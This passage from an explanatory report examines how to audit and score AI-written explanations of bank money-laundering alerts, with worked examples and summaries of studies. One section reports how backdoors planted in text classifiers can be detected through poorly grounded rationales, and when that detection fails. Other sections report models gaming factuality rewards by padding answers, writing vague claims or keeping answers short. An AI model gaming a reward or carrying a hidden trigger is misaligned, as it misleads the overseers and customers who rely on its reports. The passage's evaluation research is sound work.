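The auditor must make each edit everywhere the relevant information appears in the file. Abbas and colleagues first changed values in the text of passages but not in their titles, so a model could still read the original year in a heading. This roughly doubled the measured rate of answers from memory. In the bank's file, the alert might have the heading "possible structuring", which would give the system a reason to escalate whatever the table contained.

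One rerun is not enough, because the recommendation can vary by chance. Any edit may also change the recommendation, whatever its content. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had models choose between candidates and name a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi then added either a sentence with that fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one run with three models, there were 25 cases where only the relevant sentence made the model switch to that candidate and seven where only the irrelevant one did. The stated reason therefore seems to have had some effect, although the other runs did not clearly confirm this. Irrelevant sentences also had an effect, which was stronger when they were added to the rejected candidate's profile than to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned.

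The auditor should therefore compare the real edit with a harmless one, such as adding a note about the restaurant's opening hours. Suppose the system escalates in seven of ten runs on the original file, six of ten with the harmless note, and one of ten with the lower deposits. The effect of lowering the deposits is then 50 percentage points (0.6 − 0.1), rather than the 60 points found by comparing with the original file.

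Editing the stated reasons can show that they were not decisive. To find out what was, the auditor has to change facts that the explanation leaves out, for instance by removing R4 to test whether the earlier alert mattered. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this search by having a language model propose factors that might affect a decision and write versions of each case with and without them. A statistical test then identified the factors that changed decisions but did not appear in the explanations. In loan, hiring and university admissions decisions, they found effects of gender, ethnicity and less expected factors such as formal writing. Most of the hiring effects were between three and five percentage points. A bank could not detect effects that small by testing a single alert and would need to run the comparison on hundreds or thousands of files.

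### A test on simulated money-laundering alerts

Torres and colleagues built a system for anti-money-laundering alerts that changes facts and also removes cited records. It removes records to find "decorative citations", which appear in the explanation but don't affect the decision. They compared the full system with a model without retrieval and with a version that had retrieval but no intervention tests.

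| Measure | No retrieval | Retrieval only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity: share of cited identifiers that exist in the file | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support: share of sentences whose names and figures appear in the cited records | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Faithfulness under removal: how often the citations and the rationale or decision change properly after a key record is removed | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

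Retrieval almost eliminated invented citations but left faithfulness under removal at 0.57. Adding the intervention tests raised faithfulness to 0.76 but barely changed citation validity.

The gain may be smaller in a real bank. The alerts were synthetic, and the researchers wrote the policy documents themselves. The public data mostly labelled alerts as suspicious or not, so they had to map those labels onto "dismiss", "monitor" and "escalate". No experienced investigators reviewed the explanations. While preparing its output, the full system also used the same kind of test that the researchers later used to score it, which probably favoured it over the other versions.

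### Unnatural edits and duplicate evidence

One objection to intervention tests is that a changed file may be unlike anything the system normally receives. The largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested detected many of the edits. In about a quarter of cases, its answer included both the false value from the passage and the true one, and flagged an apparent error in the source. For one model, the measured rate of answers from memory rose from 4.6% when the false year was two to five years from the true one to 16.3% when it was more than a century away. Torres and colleagues also warn that an edit can be mathematically small but unrealistic.

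Deposits of $4,000 are ordinary for a restaurant, but the monitoring software would probably not have raised an alert about them, so the edited file is odd. The auditor can partly check whether this affected the result by comparing it with real alerts that had smaller deposits but were otherwise similar.

Another objection is that several records may each be enough to support the answer. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for copies of the same fact in long documents. The researchers hid the passage where annotators had located a fact and asked the question again. Where the document contained another copy, between 41% and 56% of correct answers stayed correct after this but failed once every known copy was hidden. Only 25 to 32 questions per model had another copy, but copies are common in the kind of document a bank uses, and 14 of the 26 questions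 about financial reports had one.

An auditor who deletes only R1 could wrongly conclude that the deposits played no part, because the system can still read the same total in the alert's description. Changing every copy of the total avoids this mistake. As Yuan and colleagues point out, the result then shows whether the answer depends on the total, but not which copy the model read. The bank usually needs to know only whether the answer depends on it.

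The same difficulty arises when two facts would each justify the decision. Suppose the system escalates if the deposits are near the threshold or if the total is high. Removing either reason alone doesn't change the decision, so an auditor who made only the last two edits in the table above would wrongly conclude that neither reason mattered. Lowering all nine deposits to $4,000 removes both reasons and stops the escalation. Two reasons have four combinations of present and absent, but six have 64, so for longer explanations the auditor has to choose which combinations to test.

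### Poorly grounded explanations as a sign of tampering

An explanation that doesn't match the input can also be a sign that someone has tampered with the model. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The model works normally unless its input contains a secret trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because their inputs don't contain the trigger.

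Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested whether explanations could reveal such tampering in models that sort texts into categories. They asked each model for a label and a short rationale, measured how closely the rationale's wording matched the input, and flagged rationales whose match was unusually poor relative to 256 clean examples. The tampering had changed the label without teaching the model a rationale to go with it, so the rationale often had little to do with the text. Across 40 combinations of model, dataset and type of tampering, the AUROC was at least 0.98 in 37, with false alarms on no more than 3.7% of clean inputs.

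The signal largely disappeared when the tampering also taught the model to write rationales that looked well grounded. On one dataset, the AUROC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57. Further checks on quoted evidence raised it to 0.63–0.67, but roughly half of the attacks still went undetected, even at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Good support scores therefore would not rule out tampering, and Liu and Zou call explanations "useful traces, not certificates". If scores suddenly fell for one type of alert, a bank would have reason to examine the model as well as the explanations, although a retrieval fault would be a more likely cause than tampering.

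## Combining the verdicts into a score, and how the score can be inflated

A scorer gives a verdict on each claim, but the bank has to release or hold back the whole explanation, so it needs a rule for combining the verdicts. Some rules give a high score to an explanation with a serious fault, and a writing model can raise most scores without explaining the decision any better.

### Four ways to combine verdicts

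The simplest score is the share of claims that the records support, as in FActScore. The bank's explanation scores 3/6, or 0.50. This score works well for comparing two versions of the system across thousands of alerts, where a few wrong verdicts have little effect on the average. It works poorly for deciding whether to release a single explanation. If C5 appeared alongside 19 supported claims, the explanation would score 0.95 and still accuse a customer of money laundering without evidence.

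Under a *worst-claim* rule, an explanation passes only if every claim in it passes. This rule suits explanations that are released without a human reading them first, but longer explanations fail more often. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of a fault, 26% of explanations with six claims would fail, and 64% of those with 20.

The bank can also weight claims by importance. If C4, C5 and C6 each counted three times as much as a claim about the deposits, the score would fall to 3/12, or 0.25. Reviewers can use weighted scores to put the most harmful explanations first in the queue. Someone has to choose the weights, though, and enough minor claims can still outweigh a serious fault.

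The last option is to keep the flags separate and not compute a total. For the bank alert, the flags would be one overstatement, one unsupported jump and one contradiction. Flags are useful for repair because they let the system soften C4, delete C5 and correct C6, whereas a score of 0.50 doesn't show what to change.

A bank can use these together by storing the flags, applying the worst-claim rule to releases, and tracking the share of supported claims from month to month.

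### GSAR's weighted score

Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes a more elaborate score for AI agents that investigate computer failures and report on the cause. A language model sorts the claims in a report into four classes, and a program computes:

score = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

- G is the total weight of the *grounded* claims, which the evidence supports.
- K is the total weight of the *complementary* claims. These offer a valid alternative view that neither repeats nor conflicts with the grounded claims, such as "the deposits could also be ordinary restaurant takings".
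- U is the total weight of the *ungrounded* claims, for which there is no support.
- X is the total weight of the *contradicted* claims.
- ρ (rho) is the penalty for contradiction, from 0 to 1. The default is 0.5.

A claim's weight depends on its type of evidence. By default, a claim that matches a tool's output has a weight of 1.00, and an inference has a weight of 0.60.

GSAR has no class for overstatement, so C4 counts as ungrounded. The bank's explanation then has three grounded claims, two ungrounded and one contradicted. With equal weights, it scores 3/6 = 0.50 under the full penalty for contradiction (ρ = 1), 3/5.5 = 0.55 under the default (ρ = 0.5), and 3/5 = 0.60 with no penalty (ρ = 0).

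Because ρ cannot exceed 1, a contradicted claim never lowers the score more than an unsupported one does, and by default it counts half as much. For a bank, a contradicted claim should count more than an unsupported one, because the bank's file contains evidence against C6. Raising ρ to 2 would give a score of 3/7, or 0.43, and scores would still stay between 0 and 1.

The evidence weights cause a similar problem. If C1 to C3 count 1.00 each and C4 to C6 count 0.60 each because they are inferences, the default score rises to 3/4.5, or 0.67. The accusation in C5 lowers the score less because it is an inference.

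The system then uses the score to choose one of three actions. At 0.80 or above, it releases the report. From 0.65 up to 0.80, it rewrites the report from the same evidence. Below 0.65, it revises its plan and gathers more evidence, which uses far more resources. After two such attempts, it stops and marks the report as degraded.

With equal weights, the bank's explanation scores below 0.65 whatever the penalty, so the system would gather more evidence. But C4 and C6 don't need more evidence, because R3 and R4 already contain the right wording and facts. The system can't choose a different repair for each claim from a single score for the whole explanation. Kamelhar recommends storing the full set of verdicts with the score, which also lets a user change the weights later without repeating the investigation.

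### What the tests of GSAR measured

Kamelhar tested the score on claims from FEVER, the collection about Wikipedia articles, with four language models as judges. In the most realistic test, another model wrote short summaries with instructions to include at least one confident statement that the evidence did not support. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, 63% of 1,000 such summaries met the 0.80 cut-off for release, compared with 12% with Claude Opus 4.7. The same cut-off can therefore be much stricter with one judge than with another, and an average can easily hide an unsupported statement.

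Setting ρ to 0 removes a positive term from the denominator, which can only raise the score. Kamelhar presents the resulting rise of 0.02 to 0.06 in average scores as evidence that the penalty prevents inflation, but the rise follows mostly from the score's design. The penalty also works only while the contradicted claim remains in the text. If the writing model deletes C6, the default score rises from 0.55 to 0.60.

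A language model, rather than people, graded the reports. Its grades correlated at +0.53 with the scores on 50 single claims. On 50 of the deliberately flawed summaries, which are closer to a bank's explanations, the correlation was −0.24 (interval −0.49 to +0.02). These results therefore give no evidence that a higher score meant a better summary.

With GPT-5.4, GSAR also put only 24% of the refuted claims in the "contradicted" class. Vectara's HHEM gave low scores to all of the refuted claims, and RAGAS, another support measure based on a language model, gave low scores to 63%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GSAR, because HHEM was trained partly on FEVER, and because refuted claims that GSAR called "ungrounded" were counted as missed.

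### Padding, omission and vagueness

If the writing model adds six trivial claims that the records support, such as "The customer has an account" and "The deposits were in cash", the share of supported claims rises from 3/6 to 9/12, or 0.75, even though C4 to C6 remain in the explanation. Under GSAR's default penalty with equal weights, adding seven trivial claims would give a score of 10/12.5, or the 0.80 needed for release.

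*Core* (2024) demonstrates this kind of padding with biographies made up of statements like "Kalki Koechlin is a person that exists." It counters the padding by scoring only a subset of distinct, informative claims. This filter is mainly useful against a model that has learned to pad, and it makes little difference in ordinary text. *DnDScore* (2024) reports that removing duplicates changed most FActScores by no more than two percent, although the filter kept several claims equivalent to "Dr. Dre was a rapper".

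Informative facts can also be padding if they don't answer the question. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, removed irrelevant claims from long answers before scoring them. The share of supported claims fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. These figures are upper limits, because human checkers agreed with only 55% of the removals they reviewed.

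Omitting claims raises the score even more. If the writing model drops C4, C5 and C6, the remaining three claims score 3/3, or 1.00. The explanation would then contain no false statements, but the investigator would read about the deposits and the high total without learning of the earlier alert in R4, the record most favourable to the customer.

One safeguard is to measure how much verified content an explanation contains. A common version sets an expected number of supported claims, K (not the K in GSAR's formula), and combines two shares:

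recall at K = the smaller of 1 and (supported claims / K)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

Precision here is the share of claims that the records support. F1@K depends heavily on K, which researchers often set to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing. Amatya and colleagues found that comparing a different set of models could change F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

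A second safeguard is a checklist of facts that every explanation of a given type of alert must state. For structuring alerts, the bank could require the deposits, the expected volume, the policy's actual wording and the outcome of earlier similar alerts. The bank should write the list before seeing the explanation. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this idea in training, with a factual checklist prepared in advance for each question and a penalty for excessive length.

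The next table compares these measures, with K set to 6. The corrected version keeps C1 to C3 and adds that the pattern may indicate structuring, that the customer owns a restaurant, and that the bank closed a similar alert after seeing till receipts.

| Version of the explanation | Share supported | F1@6 | Required facts stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 of 4 |
| Six trivial claims added | 0.75 | 0.86 | 2 of 4 |
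| C4 to C6 removed | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2 of 4 |
| Corrected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |

F1@6 penalises the omission but gives the padded version a high score. Padding doesn't affect the checklist, but the checklist can't detect C5, because an explanation can include all four required facts and still make an accusation. The bank therefore needs both the checklist and a check on every claim.

The checklist can also catch vagueness if it requires specific values. In the corrected version, "The customer made several cash deposits in March" could replace both C1 and C2 without lowering the share of supported claims from 1.00. Needless hedging has the same effect. A checklist that requires the total of $84,300 would mark the vague version as incomplete.

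### Deleting claims to reach a target

Some systems delete every claim whose score falls below a cut-off. They set the cut-off on labelled examples so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, all the claims that remain in an answer are right. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, point out that an empty answer counts as a success under this standard. They propose several measures to report with it:

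- *Non-empty rate:* the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- *Non-vacuous factuality:* the share of non-empty answers in which every remaining claim is right.
- *Sufficient correctness:* the share of answers that still contain enough correct information to answer the question.

They also report *power*, an existing measure of the share of true claims that survive.

A strict target can have severe drawbacks. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested targets from 80% to 95% with Llama 3.1 8B on questions that need several documents.

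| Measure | Target of 80% | Target of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 67% | 11% |
| Answers with any claims left | 81% | 21% |
| Remaining claims with support | 90% | 87% |
| Non-empty answers with full support | 77% | 89% |

The stricter target produced a higher share of fully supported answers among non-empty answers. But the share of all questions with a non-empty, fully supported answer fell from 62% to 19% (the second row multiplied by the fourth). *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman, 2026) found a similar trade-off in systems that choose when to search again. Repair in VERITYGATE also reduced the number of passing claims for two models.

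A checklist drawn from the records would reveal that the bank's explanation omitted R4. Power would not, because it counts true claims that the filter removed, and the original explanation never contained a true claim about R4.

### Judges that pass unsupported claims

Even a good formula gives an inflated score if the verdicts are too lenient. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedGEO*, studied this in product search, where sellers can invent details to make a listing look more relevant. They wrote several versions of product descriptions for 50 shopping queries, some with details supported by the evidence (listing records, buyer reviews and certification registers) and some with unsupported details.

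Two people labelled 370 claims from ten of the queries, and three language models judged the same claims using the evidence. The models accepted 18%, 45% and 55% of the unsupported claims. The model that accepted 55% also declined to judge many claims, so it failed to flag 73% of the unsupported ones. At least 92% of the claims each model labelled unsupported were in fact unsupported, so the models' errors mostly raise the score. If an explanation had ten supported and ten unsupported claims, judges with these acceptance rates and no other errors would score it between 0.59 and 0.78 on average, instead of 0.50.

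None of the models met the standard that Xia and colleagues had set in advance, a kappa of at least 0.60 and an average F1 across the labels of at least 0.75. The best reached a kappa of 0.44 and an F1 of 0.37. The F1 requirement was hard to meet, since even the labels that the researchers assigned when they built the test reached only 0.69. The models came from two families, so stronger judges might do better.

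Unsupported detail moved a product up slightly with one of the three ranking models, by an average of between a quarter and just over a third of a place in a list of five. The effect was weak with the second model and absent with the third.

Missing records had the opposite effect on honest sellers. Xia and colleagues lowered the ranking of products with unsupported claims, using their own labels instead of a model's. With complete records, descriptions with honest detail reached the top three 75% of the time. When they removed the records behind those details, the rate fell to 45%, close to the 43% for invented detail. A bank would face the same problem if its search missed R4. An accurate sentence about the till receipts would count as unsupported, and deleting it would raise the score.

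### Models trained on support scores

A language model can learn to exploit these weaknesses if its training rewards a high support score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested this at Meta with Llama 3.1 8B. Their reward had up to three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μQ

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. Q is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights given to detail and overall quality. The researchers then measured how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers, where 50% means no change.

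| Parts of the reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The answers became more accurate by this measure and made more supported claims, but without the quality term they became less useful. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave his profession and then a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answers did not get shorter, partly because the formula gives one supported claim out of one a score of only 1/2, while 50 out of 50 earn 50/51.

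*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, with other rewards, models did learn to avoid errors by writing brief, uninformative answers. Rewarding the number of claims restored the length but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods compared on three benchmarks.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reported better results with a worst-claim reward. The model earned 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. In biographies by Qwen3-8B, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6), so the lost claims were mostly errors. The model's score on a general test of answer quality fell only slightly, from 54.7 to 53.9. A model trained on the share of supported claims scored 42.2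 and tended to write vague, obviously true statements. The model could still game the worst-claim reward by writing very short answers, and it did so when the researchers loosened the constraint that kept it close to its original behaviour.

An independent comparison by Amatya and colleagues found much smaller gains. They retrained one 8-billion-parameter model with five published methods, including Meta's but not the worst-claim reward, and tested each retrained model the same way. No method clearly improved on the original model, with two exceptions. Meta's method showed a small gain after irrelevant claims were removed, and FAITH showed a misleading one. FAITH's biographies averaged 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the original model. Their share of supported claims was the highest, 37% against 35%, because they made too few claims to get much wrong.

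The comparison doesn't refute Meta's results, because its run in Meta's original setup used only a tenth of the published training steps. It also gives little evidence that Meta's reward caused padding. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with that reward, but the rate was about as high or higher for the other methods that produced long answers.

Rewarding completeness alone causes the opposite problem. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found that models trained to cover every point on a marking scheme wrote longer answers with more unnecessary or incorrect content. They added a reward term that required each part of an answer to be both necessary and correct. On one set of medical questions, the trained model's win rate against the original rose from 11% to 68%, with similar coverage and shorter answers.

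A bank that trains its writing model on support scores should therefore include a measure of completeness in the reward and test the trained model with a different scorer. It should also compare the number of claims and the checklist results before and after training. If the support score rises while either the claim count or the checklist results fall, the model may have learned to leave things out.

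## Checking the scorer against human judgement

A lenient scorer inflates every measure a bank computes from its verdicts, and a strict one produces more false alarms than reviewers can handle. To find out which it has, the bank needs people to judge a sample of the same claims. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the share of answers a model accepts is generally a biased estimate of the share that are correct, and that evaluations typically report it without a margin of error.

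### Drawing and labelling the sample

The check has five steps:

1. *Write down the standard.* A short guide defines each label, gives examples, and states how much common knowledge a reader may use.
2. *Draw claims at random from both groups.* Flagged claims reveal only false alarms. To estimate what the scorer misses, people also have to read claims that it accepted.
3. *Have two people label each claim separately.* They get the claim, the sentence it came from and the records, but not the scorer's verdict.
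4. *Settle disagreements.* The two discuss the claim or a third person decides. The bank keeps the original labels, because it needs them to calculate kappa, and marks claims that remain in dispute as ambiguous.
5. *Compare the labels with the scorer's verdicts.* The bank reports precision, recall and agreement for each type of claim.

The claims used to check the scorer should come from the bank's own explanations, because a scorer's accuracy can vary with the kind of text. Vectara's classifier rarely raised a false alarm in the tests by Yu and colleagues, but its precision was only 28% on a legal chatbot's answers in *HalluDetect* (2025), largely because it flagged suggestions and common-sense remarks.

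*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also warns against tuning the scorer on the claims used to test it, and recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition. Even 30 labels give an imprecise estimate. If the scorer caught 24 of 30 contradicted claims, its recall would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 90%.

Hiding the scorer's verdict from human labellers matters because seeing it can pull their labels towards it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. A majority of five workers set the reference labels for each quote. GPT-4's tags had an F1 of 0.47 against labels from workers who had seen no suggestions, but the same tags scored 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions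 made the workers more confident but no faster. The effect may be weaker on C1, because the total in R1 leaves less room for interpretation than themes in a conversation do. Judging whether "proves" goes too far in C4 is much less clear-cut than judging C1.

Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims in this way to check the automatic verdicts in their comparison of training methods. The kappa for agreement between the two was only 0.50. On the claims where they agreed, their labels matched 97% of the scorer's "supported" verdicts but 65% of its "unsupported" ones. Rejections were the more reliable verdicts for the judges that Xia and colleagues tested, so a bank can't assume in advance which kind of verdict will be more reliable.

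An average over all claims can also hide a type of error that the scorer often misses. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a program that looked for invented figures in financial text missed 1% of the most obvious errors but 47% of errors in the absolute size of a number. Reading the false alarms as well as counting them is also useful because it can reveal a shared cause. Six of the seven false alarms for obvious errors happened because the program misread correct amounts written as "$X million".

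### When errors are rare

Suppose the bank's explanations contain 10,000 claims, of which 500 are unsupported. The scorer catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the supported ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Other claims | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 875 flags are right, a precision of 46%. The false-alarm rate is low, but it applies to 19 times as many claims as the recall does. In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are faulty, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of sound claims that the scorer flags:

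precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The same scorer would look very different on other test sets:

| Share of claims that are unsupported | Precision of the same scorer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 1% | 14% |

A vendor that tests its scorer on a collection in which half the explanations are faulty could therefore truthfully report a precision of 94%, even though most of the scorer's flags would be wrong at this bank. Overlooking how common the errors are is called the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that the fallacy affects summaries based on precision but not those based on the ROC curve, such as AUROC.

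Plain accuracy is no better as a guide. The scorer in the example judges 94.25% of the claims correctly, while one that accepted every claim would judge 95% correctly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the same warning about judges that accept most answers.

*HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors for invented content in scientific peer reviews. Experts had found 20 such cases in 1,161 authentic reviews. A detector trained for the task caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so only 7% of its flags were right. Even so, people checking the flagged reviews would have to read less than a quarter of the total. Claude Opus 4.7, using only a prompt, caught 17 of the 20 with three or four false alarms. The better choice depends on how much harm the three missed cases could do.

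Recall is also hard to measure when errors are rare. About 1.1% of the unflagged claims in the example are faulty, so a random sample of 100 of them has a one-in-three chance of containing no faulty claims. If that happened, the bank would conclude that its scorer misses no faulty claims.

Suppose the bank instead labels 200 flagged and 400 unflagged claims, and finds 92 faults in the first group and four in the second. It would be wrong to report a recall of 92/96, or 96%, because the sample includes 23% of the flagged claims but only 4% of the unflagged ones. Each group has to be scaled up to its full size:

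- Faults among flagged claims: 92/200 × 875 ≈ 403
- Faults among unflagged claims: 4/400 × 9,125 ≈ 91
- Recall: 403 / (403 + 91) ≈ 82%

The result depends heavily on the four faults in the second group. If people had found eight instead, the estimate would have been 69%. It therefore makes sense to use most of the labelling budget on unflagged claims, even though most of them turn out to be sound.

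Once the bank knows *r* and *f*, it can estimate how many claims are faulty in a later month without labelling them all. Rearranged for flags, the formula in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* is:

share of faulty claims = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (8.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 5%, which is correct. If the false-alarm rate were really 6%, the answer would be 3.7%. Running the scorer on more claims does not reduce the uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, because that rate is estimated from the human-labelled sample. The formula also assumes that *r* and *f* have not changed since the bank measured them.

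### An audit of every flag

Few researchers have checked a scorer's flags as thoroughly as Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid did in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (November 2026). They used 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. A hundred of the questions described a patient, and the rest asked about facts such as a treatment threshold.

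GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model, split the answer into claims and compared the claims about the guidelines with five retrieved passages. It flagged a claim only if a passage contradicted it. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the flagged claims, up to three times. The researchers ran the whole process three times with each of four search settings, which produced 1,920 final answers.

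The first check raised 606 flags, and the researchers audited all of them by hand.

| Result of the audit | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the guideline contradicts the claim | 284 | 47% |
| Scorer error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| The claim is right according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows another version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

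Counting every flag as a hallucination would have given about twice as many hallucinations as there were. The best search setting, which looked only in the relevant section of the relevant guideline, raised precision to just 51%.

These precision figures may be somewhat too low. The study's clinical expert, a practising internist, confirmed the true hallucinations but did not review the 235 supposed scorer errors. GPT-5.4, acting as a second scorer, also judged 113 of those 235 claims to be contradicted. If it was right about all 113, precision would be 66%. But the two models may tend to misread the same passages, in which case a second model would be poor at catching false alarms.

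The audit grouped the 284 true hallucinations into 59 distinct errors, since many were the same mistake repeated in different runs. Twenty-five were wrong numbers, such as a shifted threshold. The second most common kind, with 14, was errors of strength or logic, such as "is recommended" where the guideline had "should be considered". This is the same kind of fault as C4.

A single run found 36% to 41% of the 59 errors, depending on the search setting, and three runs together found 71% to 80%. More than half of the errors caught in each setting appeared in only one of the three runs. Some of the gain came because the writing model wrote a new answer for each run and did not always repeat its mistakes. The real recall could be lower, because the 59 include only errors that the scorer flagged at least once.

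To look for errors the scorer had missed, the expert reviewed 100 claims it had accepted, without seeing any verdicts. These came from a sample of 300 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 had already judged, and included all 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed and 89 of the 289 that it accepted. Three of the 11 and two of the 89 were wrong. After weighting, Masimov and colleagues estimated a miss rate of 3.2% among accepted claims, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

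The scorer accepted 14,274 claims, and the estimated miss rate of 3.2% implies that about 452 of them were errors. It caught 284 errors, so its estimated recall is about 39%, with an interval of 23% to 75%. A scorer can miss most of the errors and still have a low miss rate if most claims are right.

The two scorers had a kappa of 0.505 over all 906 verdicts that GPT-5.4 rechecked, but their disagreements were still useful. Accepted claims that the second scorer disputed were wrong 27% of the time, compared with 2% for other accepted claims, so a bank with little time for review could start with the disputed ones.

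The rewriting step fixed most of the errors it received but also added new ones. The researchers found 49 real errors among the claims that the scorer still flagged in the final answers. Rewriting had introduced 17 of these (35%), often because the scorer had rejected a correct claim and the writing model had then changed it into a wrong one.

Masimov and colleagues report that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error. That figure is too low because it leaves out errors in claims the scorer accepted. An estimated 452 errors went undetected, or roughly one for every four answers.

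The whole project cost $51.82 in model fees, so repeated runs are affordable. Only one clinician approved the questions, confirmed the hallucinations and reviewed the accepted claims, so the study does not measure how much two experts would have agreed.

### Faults in the reference labels

Human labels contain mistakes too, and some claims have no clear answer. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to separate mislabelled examples from ambiguous ones in a set of 1,749, drawn from 14 datasets used to test scorers. Four language models judged each example. Software then selected 344 examples for people to inspect. In each of these, at least one model disagreed with the existing label, and three further automatic checks found nothing wrong with that model's reasoning.

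Two annotators read the model's reasoning for each example and judged whether it was correct and whether anything about the example was debatable. When both found nothing debatable, the example counted as a wrong original label if both found the reasoning correct, and as a model error if both found it incorrect. All other examples counted as ambiguous. After a second look at some of the disagreements, there were 117 wrong labels, 68 model errors and 159 ambiguous examples.

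Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the scorers. MiniCheck, a small specialised model, fell from second place to fifth out of nine. On the ambiguous examples alone, the small Llama 3.1 8B had a higher F1 than OpenAI's much stronger o1 (13.5 against 9.4). This is partly because an example could enter this group only if a capable model had disagreed with its label.

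Wrong and ambiguous labels made up 16% of the collection, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original datasets because they had filtered and rebalanced the data. The same caution applies to any check that starts from disputed items. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found wrong reference answers for 23.8% of the cybersecurity questions it checked, but it checked only questions whose answers models had disputed, so the figure is not an error rate for the full tests.

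The most common causes of ambiguity were incomplete information in the document and wording with more than one reasonable reading. In the bank's file, for example, R3 refers to deposits "just under" the $10,000 threshold, and people might disagree about whether that covers the smallest deposit in R1, which is $8,900. The bank can settle some of these cases by adding a rule to the labelling guide. For the rest, it should report the scorer's results with and without the ambiguous claims, so that nobody mistakes a difference of opinion for a fault in the scorer.

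Expertise does not guarantee good labels either. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD students checked claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own specialities. A quarter of the claims were hidden test items with known answers, and the students got 60.8% of these right. About four in five test items contained a planted error, so a student who rejected every item would have scored about 80%. The students therefore probably accepted many of the planted errors. Their task was much harder than checking a bank alert, because a single claim could require hours of searching through scientific papers.

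The students then reviewed their own labels against an AI checker's verdicts and evidence, knowing that either they or the checker could be wrong. Accuracy on the test items rose to about 80% after the first round and 90.9% after the third, with a stronger checker each time. In the first round, students changed their answer in 80% of cases where they were wrong and the checker was right, and in 17% of cases where they were right and the checker was wrong. No comparison group reviewed its labels without the checker, so part of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

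This is compatible with the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. People in that experiment saw the model's suggestions before they had formed a view, whereas the students recorded their own verdicts first and later saw evidence as well as a label. A bank can do the same by collecting blind labels, calculating the scorer's results from them, and only then showing people the scorer's reasons for the claims where they and the scorer disagree. If the bank then corrects any labels, it should report the results from before and after the corrections.

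Huang and colleagues also re-examined cases where their checker disagreed with the labels in older collections. In SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with abstracts, it disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. For 12 of these, the abstract did not justify the label. For example, the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" was labelled "supported", but the abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene and a possible link for a rare one. The annotator had missed that the claim was too broad. Experts compared the evidence on the other 17 and sided with the label on six and the checker on four, but could not decide the remaining seven.

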